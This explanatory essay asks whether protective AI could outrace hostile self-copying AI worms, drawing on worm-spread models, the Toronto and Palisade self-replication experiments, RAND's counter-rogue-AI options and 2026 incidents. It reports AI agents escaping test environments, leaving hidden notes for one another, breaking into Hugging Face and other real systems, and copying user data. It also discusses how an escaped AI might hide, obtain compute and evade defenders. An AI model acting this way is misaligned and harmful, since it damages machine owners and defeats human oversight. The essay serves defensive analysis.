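The time a hundredfold head start represents depends on how fast the worm spreads. One copy becomes a hundred after about 6.6 doublings. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. If it started from one device, it doubled every 75 minutes on average and had a hundred copies after about eight hours. Shakkottai and Srikant's *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* describes a much faster worm, comparable to the Slammer worm of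 2003, in which each copy infects 1.5 machines a minute. It would have a hundred copies after about three minutes, too soon for any person to approve a response.

Speed matters more as the number of machines grows, because the faster side has more time to pull ahead. In a race for a billion machines, a protector 1.5 times as fast would overcome the hundredfold head start and leave the hostile side with about 9%, compared with 57% in a race for a million. *Competing first passage percolation on random regular graphs* (Antunović, Dekel and colleagues, 2011) proves a similar result for large random networks in which every machine has the same number of links. If each side starts from a few machines, the slower side ends with roughly the total number of machines raised to the power of its relative speed (its speed divided by the faster side's). For a million machines and a relative speed of two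 thirds, that is of the order of 10,000 machines, or 1%, as in the table.

In *White worms don't work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable computers. They released an equally fast protective worm, or white worm, from one machine as soon as the malicious one had infected 30, or 0.01% of the total. In the median of 100 runs, the white worm saved less than 3% of the computers, close to the 3.2% given by the formula. They did not simulate a simultaneous release, but expected that even then the white worm would save only half.

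Weaver and Ellis assumed equal speeds because attackers can copy any trick that makes a white worm faster. The assumption is less certain for AI. Defenders may have a model that attackers cannot match for several months, but they also have more work to do on each machine.

### Networks where not every machine can reach every other

The simple model lets any copy reach any machine. Antunović and colleagues also studied grids, in which a machine can reach only its neighbours. Both sides end with a substantial share of the grid, however large it is, even if one side is faster and starts with a fixed share while the other starts from a single machine. Each side can expand only along its border, so the slower one can claim the territory around its starting point before the faster one arrives. Servers with public internet addresses are roughly like the random network. Machines in separate offices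 and homes are more like a grid, since an intruder often has to get through one to reach the next.

In a 2023 study that came out of a five-day workshop, Bonacina and colleagues compared three networks. In the first, each of 100 devices could reach all the others. In the second, every pair of devices had the same chance of being linked. The third was meant to have a few hubs with many links, as networks of small devices often do. They gave both worms an infection rate of 1.1 per link, where one unit of time is how long an active white worm takes to install an update. They varied the rate at which owners agreed to the dormant white worm's request to update from 0.1 to 100, and the rate at which the worm stopped waiting and acted by itself from 0.01 to 1,000.

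When every device could reach every other, the white worm eliminated the botnet under almost all settings. In the network with random links, it succeeded only if it became active quickly enough compared with the owners' response. The worm is dormant while it waits for an owner's consent, and a dormant worm does not spread. When an owner agrees to the update, the device becomes safe and the worm leaves it without having spread. If most owners respond before the worm becomes active, it dies out before reaching the other infected devices, and the botnet survives indefinitely. Waiting for consent can therefore fail to eliminate the botnet even when owners are cooperative, because each owner's consent protects only one device.

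The network meant to have hubs was the one where more than 20% of devices stayed in the botnet no matter how quickly the white worm acted. A likely reason is that the white worm deletes itself after each repair, while the malicious one stays. Once all of an infected device's neighbours are repaired, no white worm is left nearby to reach it. A protector working from its own servers would not disappear in this way.

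The 20% figure is doubtful, though. Bonacina and colleagues give 10 as the exponent that governs the number of links per device, whereas networks with large hubs usually have exponents between two and three. With an exponent of 10, a device with twice as many links as another would be about a thousand times rarer, so the network would have almost no hubs. Unless the 10 is a misprint, the result is weak evidence about networks with hubs. The study also assumes that an update makes a device completely safe, but an AI that looks for other flaws would quickly find some in updated devices.

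Real botnets also lose machines, which the simple model leaves out. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* describes how variants of Mirai competed for the same devices, with infections peaking at 600,000. Griffioen studied this competition in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, using 7,500 decoy devices and 300 million attempted break-ins. Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators had not kept launching new infections from outside. Each side's share of such devices is therefore never final, and whoever can keep sending new copies will hold the larger share. This should favour a lawful protector, since the police can seize a criminal's servers but have no reason to seize the protector's.

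### A worm that plans its own attacks

These older worms repeated an attack that somebody had written in advance. Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a worm that generates a new attack for each machine, which makes it a better guide to a race between AI systems. In each of 15 trials, they released it into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small devices, and left it alone for seven days. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor.

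In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The paper gives the last two figures as 73.8% and 61.8% of the network. The 61.8% is correct, but the 73.8% should be 70%, because it is the number of machines controlled divided by the number of flaws identified. News reports repeated the higher figure. For example, *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (Goldman, 2026) put the share at nearly three-quarters of the machines.

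Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Attempts usually failed because the model wrote faulty code. The worm did well overall because its copies kept trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in four would be 90%. The worm could also use public advisories to exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three additional machines with such flaws.

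The worm was slow, however, and needed about five days to reach half the network. Each target took hundreds of calls to the model. The worm grew from one copy to about 16 in that time, which amounts to a doubling every 30 hours, compared with 75 minutes for Mirai. A real outbreak may be even slower, because the model ran on a shared pool of graphics processors in the main runs. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine with a graphics processor in 69% of 32 attempts. The worm's growth was also roughly linear at first rather than exponential, so the simple growth model may overstate how quickly such a worm would initially spread.

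The main objection is that the test was too easy. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, every machine could reach every other, and no security software interfered with the worm. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University calls the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*. He adds that even basic monitoring could have detected some of its activity. Guan and colleagues acknowledge all these limits, and deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

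Every target had a flaw to find, which also matters for the race. A worm with a fixed attack can test a secure machine in a fraction of a second and move on, but an AI worm might spend hours on one before giving up. If only one machine in ten had a flaw, the AI worm would need many times more computation for each capture. Hardening most machines would therefore slow an AI worm's attack on the rest, even if it didn't stop the attack.

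Gary McGraw, who heads an AI security non-profit, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos" because a small, freely available model was enough. The comparison is doubtful, since Mythos found unknown flaws in well-tested software, while the Toronto worm used known kinds of flaw that researchers had planted. But McGraw is right that the model's availability matters, because no company can switch off a worm that runs on an open-weight model.

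### Copying a whole model

A month before the Toronto paper, the research group Palisade tested whether AI agents could break into a server and set up a working copy of a language model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). A run counted as successful if the copy answered questions. The Qwen models, whose weights are openly available, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

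| Model | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

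Three of the ten models never produced a working copy, and the other seven had success rates from 6% to 81%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which is reasonable for measuring ability, and an attacker can often get past a refusal by rewording the request. The improvement from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 within nine months matters more than any single rate. All of these models are now well behind the best.

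Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, or 54 minutes per copy. If every copy could make another every 54 minutes, one copy would become a million in about 18 hours.

Nothing in the experiment suggests that this could happen yet. Air and colleagues gave the agent the name of its target, and each target had one easy flaw and no defences. The targets also stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find vulnerable servers that also have powerful graphics processors. Air and colleagues consider the scarcity of such servers the most likely bottleneck.

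Copying a model also means moving a lot of data, about 119 gigabytes for the biggest one in the experiment. Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs a security testing company, told Goldman that such transfers give defenders a chance to notice the worm, though the advantage will shrink as models get smaller. Air and colleagues doubt that defenders would react in time, because each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies typically need ten days to detect an intrusion.

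AISI's Zero Energy test weakened the objection that AI can break into only deliberately weak machines, but nobody was defending the test's network either, and the models did not have to copy themselves. No published experiment has combined difficult targets, active defenders and self-copying.

### Protecting machines from a data centre

A protective AI can use the same skills to get in, but unlike a rogue AI, it doesn't have to run on the machines it enters. It can work from its operator's data centre and connect to each machine only for as long as the repair takes. It doesn't have to transfer 119 gigabytes to the machine or use a graphics processor there, so it can secure a cheap router as easily as a large server.

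A fixed number of servers delivers patches at a constant rate, while a worm spreads faster as it infects more machines. Shakkottai and Srikant compared two ways of distributing a patch to 360,000 vulnerable machines during an attack by a worm like Code Red, which attacked web servers in 2001. In the first, a fixed set of servers sent out the patch, each delivering 300 patches in the time one copy of the worm needed to infect one machine. After about seven hours, 200,000 machines were still infected, and removing the worm took about 25 hours. In the second, patched machines passed the patch on to others at up to twice the worm's speed. The worm peaked at around 1,000 machines and was gone in about five hours.

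All the machines in that model were enrolled to receive updates, so they could share patches without break-ins. Patch sharing can therefore give owners who have agreed to automatic updates most of a white worm's speed without its legal problems. It would not reach neglected machines, which are not enrolled.

Whether a data centre can keep up depends on how quickly the hostile AI spreads. Suppose a protector can secure 100,000 of a million machines a day, and a hostile worm starts from one machine on the same day. If the worm doubles daily when targets are plentiful, the protector finishes after ten days and the worm ends with about 32 machines. If the worm doubles hourly, it ends with about 88% of the million machines. To hold this faster worm to about 32 machines, the protector would have to secure 100,000 machines an hour.

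A protector of this size would easily reach weak machines before the Toronto worm, which took more than a day to double, but not before a worm that kept up the pace of Palisade's demonstration. Better models will speed up both sides, but the protector can rent more computers in advance, whereas the worm has to capture its computers as it spreads.

Guan and colleagues point out that a worm running on stolen computers costs the attacker nothing per additional victim, while defenders pay for everything. This is a serious problem for a small company, but much less so for a government. If securing a machine took $5 of computing, a million machines would cost $5 million. The cost would fall quickly for identical devices, because the AI needs to work out an entry method and a repair only once per router model. A hostile AI could reuse its work in the same way.

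Defenders can also gain time by slowing the worm. *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) analyses a system in which dedicated servers pass on an alert about a new worm. Each alerted server then filters out the worm's traffic and distributes the patch in its own part of the network. An alert can arrive sooner than a patch because it is much smaller. AI could help write the filter, but the network operators would have to agree to use it.

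### Why a repair takes longer than a break-in

A hostile AI only has to take control of a machine, but a protective one also has to choose the right repair, install it, and check that the flaw is gone and the machine still works. If these steps made a protective worm half as fast as its rival, the rival would take 99.9% of the machines from an equal start.

Failed attempts also hurt a protector more than an attacker. The Toronto worm failed about 1.3 times for every machine it took over. If one failed attempt in a hundred crashed the target, a protector with the same success rate would crash almost 13,000 machines while securing a million. A hostile AI would lose 1.3% of its potential gains and could carry on. Even a successful repair can do harm if it requires a restart, and Weaver and Ellis warn that restarting a critical system may be worse than leaving a mild infection alone.

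A careful operator would therefore secure perhaps a hundred machines, wait a day for problems to appear, secure ten thousand more, wait another day, and then secure the rest. A worm spreading at the Toronto pace would roughly triple in those two days, which the protector could tolerate. But a worm that doubled hourly could capture all million machines within the first day.

The protector can do most of the testing beforehand by buying one of each common router and preparing repairs for its known flaws. In an emergency, it can block the vulnerable service first and repair it later, much as the FBI blocked the intruders' way into hijacked routers in 2026. A block is quicker to apply and easier to undo than new firmware, but the owner can't use the service while it is blocked.

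One repair may not be enough against an AI that adapts. The simple model assumes that a secured machine stays safe. Suppose a protector closes the same flaw on 990,000 machines and leaves, but a tenth of them have another flaw that the hostile AI can find. The protector would then have to race the hostile AI again to secure those 99,000 machines. To prevent this, it would have to search each machine for every flaw an attacker might use, which would take even longer and involve inspecting other people's computers much more closely.

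### Machines behind firewalls

A firewall blocks unwanted connections between a network and the internet, and a home router does much the same for the laptops behind it. A protective AI running in a data centre can reach the router but usually not the laptops. The Toronto worm avoided this problem because Guan and colleagues started it on a machine inside the network. Real intruders often get inside by tricking an employee or using a stolen password, but a protective AI could do the same only by deceiving the people it is supposed to protect.

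Machines that only the hostile side can reach change the race more than any plausible difference in speed. If 40% of a million vulnerable machines sit behind firewalls that only the hostile side gets past, it can take those 400,000 without competition. Even if the protector wins 99% of the other 600,000, the hostile side ends up with almost 41% of the total.

The protector could go further by sending a copy of itself through each router it secures. It would then be a worm again, and its operator would have less control over where it went. Weaver and Ellis give the example of a protective worm allowed to spread only within a certain range of private addresses. Many organisations use the same private addresses for their internal networks, so if an employee takes a laptop carrying the worm to another company, the worm may find addresses in its permitted range there and start entering that company's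 machines.

Owners can protect the inside of their networks far more easily than outsiders can. They can give a defensive AI ordinary administrator access, so it doesn't have to break in. They can also divide the network into segments, so that each machine can contact only those it needs to. Guan and colleagues say that even basic segmentation would have substantially limited their worm. Segmentation would limit a protective worm just as much, which is another reason to leave this work to owners.

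The machines most useful to a rogue AI may be among the easiest to protect with their owners' consent. A rogue AI needs powerful graphics processors to run copies of a large model, and most of those belong to cloud providers, companies and universities, which have administrators who can be contacted. Securing them would leave the AI with fewer machines that can run the model, though it could still capture routers. This advantage may not last, because one model, Qwen3.6-27B, is already small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards.

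### Getting a head start

A protector that waits for signs of a hostile worm loses the head start that is so valuable in the model. If it reacts to the slightest sign, it will often be wrong. The best worm detectors that Weaver and Ellis knew of in 2006 raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. AI could investigate such alarms and dismiss most of them, but a protector that launched itself automatically would still break into many machines for no reason.

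A protective AI could instead start before any hostile AI is spreading. With months to work, it would not need to be a worm or especially fast. It could find vulnerable machines by scanning the internet, as Censys did for PHP. It could then test each repair thoroughly and stop if something went wrong. It would also have time to contact owners and internet providers first, leaving only the machines whose owners never respond.

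But the supply of vulnerable machines never runs out, because every newly discovered flaw starts another race. The protector has a head start only if its side finds the flaw first and keeps it secret until the patch is ready. With PHP2Shell, the first attempted attack came four days before the patch. A protective AI that had stayed on the machines as a guard could have won that race by installing the patch within minutes of its release, because it would already have controlled the machines and would not have had to break in again.

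## Could protective AI stop a hostile AI that is already spreading?

Protective AI could probably drive a hostile AI out of well-run networks, but nobody has a tested way to remove one from the whole internet. Securing machines in advance would slow its growth but not stop it from getting more computers, because it could still rent or buy them. In two real intrusions by AI agents in 2026, the defenders regained control, though in one they took 19 hours to start acting on an alarm.

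### What a hostile AI needs to keep going

An AI that has escaped from its developer needs processors to run on, enough memory to hold the model, and money for whatever it can't steal. Its copies have to exchange messages so they don't get in each other's way. It also has to keep people from noticing it, or at least from finding all of it. Criminals who release an AI on purpose can help it, for example by restarting it after a shutdown, though they risk exposing themselves each time. An AI that escaped on its own has no such helpers unless it recruits them.

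Securing vulnerable computers would mainly deprive a hostile AI of free computing power. If one copy of a large model needs eight graphics processors, and each rents for $2 an hour, that copy costs about $140,000 a year to run. The $250,000 that WannaCry earned for its makers would keep it running for less than two years, and a thousand copies would cost $140 million a year. One copy can work on many tasks at once, so the AI would get a lot for this money. But unlike a worm, which takes over new machines for free, it would need a steady income from honest work or fraud.

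A hostile AI with money could get computers without exploiting any vulnerability. Cloud companies rent computers to customers they have never met, and the AI could open an account under a false name or log in with somebody else's password. It could also hire a person to buy graphics cards and plug them in, who might think the employer was an ordinary start-up. Better software on other people's machines would not help, but the companies that sell computing power can make this harder by checking who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

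It would do little to stop the copies from communicating either. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had given them all the same password to the store, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw. After OpenAI restricted the store in July, agents put their messages in folder names instead. On the open internet, a hostile AI could do something similar on millions of websites.

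A hostile AI would find it harder to hide on other people's machines if their owners monitored them well. On rented machines, however, it would look like thousands of other customers who run language models. It could also avoid attention by staying small. Taking over many computers quickly is easy to notice, but a few dozen rented servers might go unnoticed for years. Staying small would make the AI less dangerous for the time being, but defenders couldn't be sure they had got rid of it.

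### Programs that fight a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do if a hostile AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It covers only measures that could work worldwide and that the country could take alone and at short notice, so it leaves out obvious first steps such as cutting the power to a particular data centre.

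Two of the measures use AI. One, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", adapts an idea from a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from machine to machine and keep the processors busy with useless calculations, so that the rogue AI couldn't use them. They would resemble the malware that criminals use to generate cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

Suppose a graphics processor has 80 gigabytes of memory and the hostile model needs 60. A program that occupies 30 gigabytes leaves only 50, so the model no longer fits. The owner can still use the remaining memory, but a hospital whose software needs more than 50 gigabytes could no longer run it on that machine. This defense works best on machines that the hostile AI hasn't reached, because an AI with administrator control can delete the program.

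Digital vermin would therefore need to be good at breaking into computers and staying there, and to change themselves faster than the hostile AI learned to remove them. Ideally they would have a kill switch, so that people could get their computers back afterwards. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, because the hostile AI might find it and use it to shut them down. Without one, though, the world might be left with digital vermin that nobody could remove, because they would have been bred to survive removal.

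The other measure is "hunter/killer AI", which looks for the rogue AI on compromised machines and removes it. It needs the same ability to break in, and it has to defeat an opponent that adapts and may have a lot of computing power. It also has to stay under human control or be reliably aligned.

Vermeer worries that no system could meet the last two requirements at once. If a person must approve each network the hunter enters, and each approval takes ten minutes, the rogue AI can move on in the meantime. A hunter that decides for itself keeps up, but its overseers learn of its mistakes only afterward. A second AI could check the hunter's decisions faster than a person could, but Vermeer thinks even this guardrail might hold the hunter back too much.

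On the other hand, the hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI has to gather computing power from scattered devices and overcome their defences to get it. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable. That assumption is reasonable for searching logs or developing exploits, because many copies of the AI can share the work, but less so for getting into a machine that has only one way in, especially if the rogue AI has closed it.

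The Hajime worm closed entrances in this way, and a hostile AI could do the same after taking over a machine. Vermeer's analysis assumes that the AI hasn't done this everywhere. PlugX was easier for the FBI to remove because the malware contained a command to delete itself, which a rogue AI is unlikely to have.

Vermeer concludes that the AI tools are highly speculative but more likely to work than the alternatives, which are poor. One alternative is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the resulting pulses damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions, but many buildings would shield the computers inside them, and other nuclear powers might think a war had begun.

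The remaining alternative is to shut down the internet. The United States might manage to switch off the central servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, but an AI could store the addresses it needs. Physically cutting the connections would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading, and people would still have to organise its removal without the internet.

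Vermeer suggests combining the measures, for example by sending in the hunter first and then restricting the internet to stop surviving copies of the hostile AI from spreading. The order matters because a hunter that works from a data centre needs the network to reach infected machines, and cutting the network first would take away its main advantage. Local disconnections seem more promising, because a company can cut its own connection to the outside world and let its defensive AI work inside.

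People who had never faced such decisions would have to make many of them within hours, so Vermeer recommends agreeing on plans with other countries in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

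### How many copies the defenders have to remove

Protective AI has to remove copies of the hostile AI faster than they multiply, but it doesn't need to find every copy on the first attempt. Suppose defenders search in rounds, removing a share *p* of the copies each time, and the surviving copies multiply by a factor *r* before the next round. The number of copies then changes by a factor of *r* × (1 − *p*) per round, so it falls only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*r*. If the copies multiply tenfold between rounds, defenders have to remove more than 90% each time to reduce their number.

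The table starts from a million hostile copies and assumes that they always find enough machines to spread to.

| Removed in each round | Growth between rounds | Copies after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | tenfold | 3.4 million |
| 90% | tenfold | 1 million |
| 95% | tenfold | 125,000 |
| 99% | tenfold | 1,000 |
| 85% | twofold | 27,000 |

A hunter that removes 85% of the copies in each search loses to an AI that multiplies tenfold between searches but easily beats one that doubles. Hardening machines beforehand slows this growth, so it can let the hunter win even if the hunter gets no better. Searching more often has the same effect because the survivors have less time to multiply.

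The calculation gives every copy the same chance of being found, which makes it too optimistic about the last few. If a hundred copies are running on servers rented under false names, or sitting on backup disks that nobody has switched on, repeating the same search won't find them. The outbreak could then start again when the defenders relax. The Blaster worm was still spreading after a year, though it could neither hide nor change its methods. Defenders should probably aim to keep the number of rogue AI copies low while they search for the rest, and expect the search to take years.

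The owner of a machine has a great advantage over a protective AI that breaks in from outside, because the owner can disconnect the machine, erase it and install clean software. A hostile AI running on the machine can do little to stop this. The hard part is noticing in time that this is necessary and knowing which machines to erase.

### How Hugging Face got its systems back

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to stop an intrusion by AI in July 2026. OpenAI models taking a security test had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the company's systems, apparently to look for material that would help them with the test.

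Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that AI helped discover the intrusion. The company uses a language model to sort through its security records, most of which are harmless. Several signals together pointed to a break-in. By then, the intruder had moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alarms had not reached people quickly enough before.

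The company then used AI agents to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days that people would usually have needed. A complete list of these passwords and keys matters because an intruder who keeps a single working key can come back after everything else has been cleaned.

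Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from somebody preparing one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log within the company's systems. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it doesn't want AI companies to drop their safeguards.

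Programmes that give vetted security teams fuller access to commercial models could also solve this problem, but only for teams that signed up before an attack. Small organisations may have neither the access nor the hardware. One reader of the company's statement asked whether a model small enough to run on a single computer would be enough. Another replied that four small desktop AI machines could run GLM-5.2. Nobody in the discussion had tried this in a real emergency.

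To recover, Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen keys and began replacing others as a precaution. It also checked that nobody had tampered with the public models or the software it distributes, since that could have spread the attack to its users. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), one shared key had given its holder unlimited power over a group of servers. Replacing that key was necessary, but giving it fewer powers from the start would have limited the damage without requiring a fast response.

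The attack was slower than one might expect from an AI. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's own account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or fewer than three a minute on average. The intruder spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside the company's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents also tried a variety of attacks that failed. Every failure can leave a trace for defenders. WeLiveSecurity (2026), the blog of the security company ESET, describes an August talk by OpenAI staff that dispelled the idea that the attack had been too fast to stop. But better models will fail less often and so leave fewer traces.

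### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had a better chance than Hugging Face to stop the attack, because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

| 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team notices agents leaving notes for one another and getting onto the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports that something is scanning the research network. Staff trace it to the test but let the test continue |
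| 5 July | After the package store breaks down, staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of it. They take it offline and cancel the agents' passwords |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet through a different flaw in the package store |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own network |
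| 20 July | OpenAI connects this with Hugging Face and starts to contain it |

On 5 July OpenAI responded competently by ordinary standards. It removed the intruders, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. But agents found another way out a day after the tests resumed. An ordinary criminal might have needed weeks to find a new flaw, or might have given up. If an AI can find one in a day, blocking the known flaw is not enough, and defenders have to keep the intruder away from the system until they have searched it for others.

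The two companies also took a while to realise that they were dealing with the same attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after its announcement on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords that it had found during its own investigation. OpenAI understood what had happened only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

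A rogue AI on stolen machines would have no developer who could switch it off. It might also attack a thousand companies at once, and each would see only its own part of the attack. Sharing evidence quickly would then be as important as having good protective AI. For example, companies could automatically exchange lists of the addresses and stolen keys an attacker uses, though they would have to take care not to reveal their customers' secrets.

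### Nineteen hours at a Dutch institute

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) lawfully does some of what this proposal would have AI do. Its volunteers scan the internet for vulnerable machines and warn the owners. In 2024 it sent warnings about more than 509,000 internet addresses, according to DIVD CSIRT, its response team. On 21 September 2026, attackers used an AI agent to break into DIVD's own network through two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, its helpdesk software.

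DIVD detected the attack after 19 minutes, the response began 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours, according to the security company Symantec's analysis of DIVD's report (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). This timeline fits DIVD's own case list, which dates the case to 22 September. *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) dates the first suspicion to 24 September, but that is when DIVD told the public.

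The whole defence took about 28 hours, of which detection took 19 minutes, or little more than 1%. An AI that spotted the attack in one minute would have saved 18 minutes, while one with permission to disconnect the helpdesk server as soon as the alarm sounded could have saved more than a day. A program that copied itself every 54 minutes, as in Palisade's demonstration, could in theory have doubled its number of copies 31 times in those 28 hours.

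Few organisations let their security software disconnect machines by itself, because false alarms are common. Disconnecting a helpdesk for an hour by mistake does little harm, but disconnecting a hospital's patient records might do a lot. Owners could decide in advance what an AI may do with each machine. For example, they could let it disconnect the helpdesk by itself but require it to call a doctor or an administrator before disconnecting the patient records.

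Even an immediate disconnection would have come too late to prevent some of the damage. WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026) reports that the agent took over an administrator's session 1.3 seconds after the administrator logged in. A session lets people keep working without retyping their password, so whoever takes over an administrator's session has the administrator's powers. No person can react within 1.3 seconds, so the protection has to be in place beforehand. For instance, the server could ask for a new confirmation from the administrator's phone before running any dangerous command.

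DIVD had divided its network into segments, and Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) quotes it as saying that this and its staff's work stopped the attackers from getting deeper. They had already copied some data, which Muncaster reports included data about the volunteers. DIVD said that it would assume a breach wherever it couldn't prove otherwise. Assuming a breach is slow and expensive, but sensible after an intruder has had administrator powers for a day.

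The agent also made the investigators' work easier. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent disrupted one of its own attacks by trying large numbers of passwords at the same time, and it explained its programs so thoroughly in comments that DIVD could easily tell what they did. During the investigation, DIVD reported the two flaws to Zammad's makers, looked for other vulnerable installations and warned their owners. It advised the owners to go offline until a fix was ready, or to switch to a newer version on which the more dangerous flaw didn't work.

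Dick O'Brien of Symantec concludes that defenders who need more than 24 hours can't compete with an attacker working at machine speed. He wants organisations to measure how fast they limit an attack, rather than how fast they install patches. Symantec sells products for limiting attacks, but DIVD's 28 hours support his advice, and no patch was available in that case.

### Would an escaped AI stay contained?

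Karnofsky, one of the more hopeful writers on this question, argued that the AIs of several responsible companies could counter rogue ones. On this view, the outcome depends on the total power of each side. An escaped AI starts with few computers and has to hide, while the companies' AIs have data centres, can work openly, and can ask the police or a cloud provider to shut off a server.

Palisade, the research group that Jeffrey Ladish directs, is more pessimistic. Companies typically need ten days to notice an intruder, so its researchers doubt they would react in time. A large advantage in computing power is of little use to defenders who don't know they are under attack. By the time they find out, the hostile AI may be running in several countries and earning money.

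The essay by otto.barten gives a different reason for doubt. Besides the rapid "blitz", it describes a slower takeover in which an AI first becomes part of important systems and acts against people later. People would have let this AI in, so patches wouldn't keep it out and hunters wouldn't be looking for it. Defences that worked would still be very valuable, since they would also protect against criminals, hostile states and companies that misuse a powerful AI.

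The events of 2026 support each side on some points. DIVD detected its intruder in minutes and Hugging Face did so within days, so ten days is too pessimistic an estimate of detection time for organisations that monitor their networks. Hugging Face also investigated with an open-weight model months behind the best, although the main intruder was an unreleased OpenAI research model. Defenders can apparently manage with a weaker AI than the attacker's when they own the machines, have the logs and can erase anything they no longer trust.

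But these organisations know far more about security than most, and even they found the intruder only after it had gained a good deal of control. OpenAI has more computing power than almost anyone, but that did not make up for a wrong decision by the staff on duty, and it did not act on warnings about its own agents for weeks. The agents at Hugging Face also did not have to find new computers to run on, hide for months or defend themselves against removal, abilities that would make a rogue AI hard to contain.

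Karnofsky is therefore probably right about an early escape by a model no better than the defenders' own, at least for companies and cloud providers with good security. They own most of the hardware that a large model needs, so an AI they kept out would have trouble growing. The doubters have the better case if the escaped model is clearly ahead of every other, or if the AIs meant to hunt it share its aims. In the second case, the defenders' total power means little because they may not control all of it.

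An experiment could settle some of this. AISI could let one copy of a model occupy its Zero Energy network for a day, with instructions to hide and survive. Another copy with the owner's administrator rights would then try to remove it. The researchers could record how many machines the defender had to erase, how long the network was out of use, and whether the intruder came back.

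## What could go wrong if an AI is trusted with other people's machines?

A protective AI could enter the wrong machines, take orders from an attacker, break millions of computers with one bad repair, or serve whoever gained control of it. AI systems have already entered the wrong machines, and researchers have demonstrated that they can take orders from an attacker. The last two failures have happened with ordinary software. Known safeguards would limit the harm but take time. That delay is usually acceptable for repairs that owners have agreed to, but often too long for defensive takeovers.

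### Entering the wrong machines

In 2026, four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while Anthropic was testing their hacking skills. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had also turned off its usual safeguards against hacking and had not said which systems the models were allowed to attack. It published a detailed assessment in September.

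| Model | What it did | How it explained the real systems it found |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by accident, tried eight times to give up, then took control of a stranger's machine | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and deleted an account | Real, but included in the exercise |
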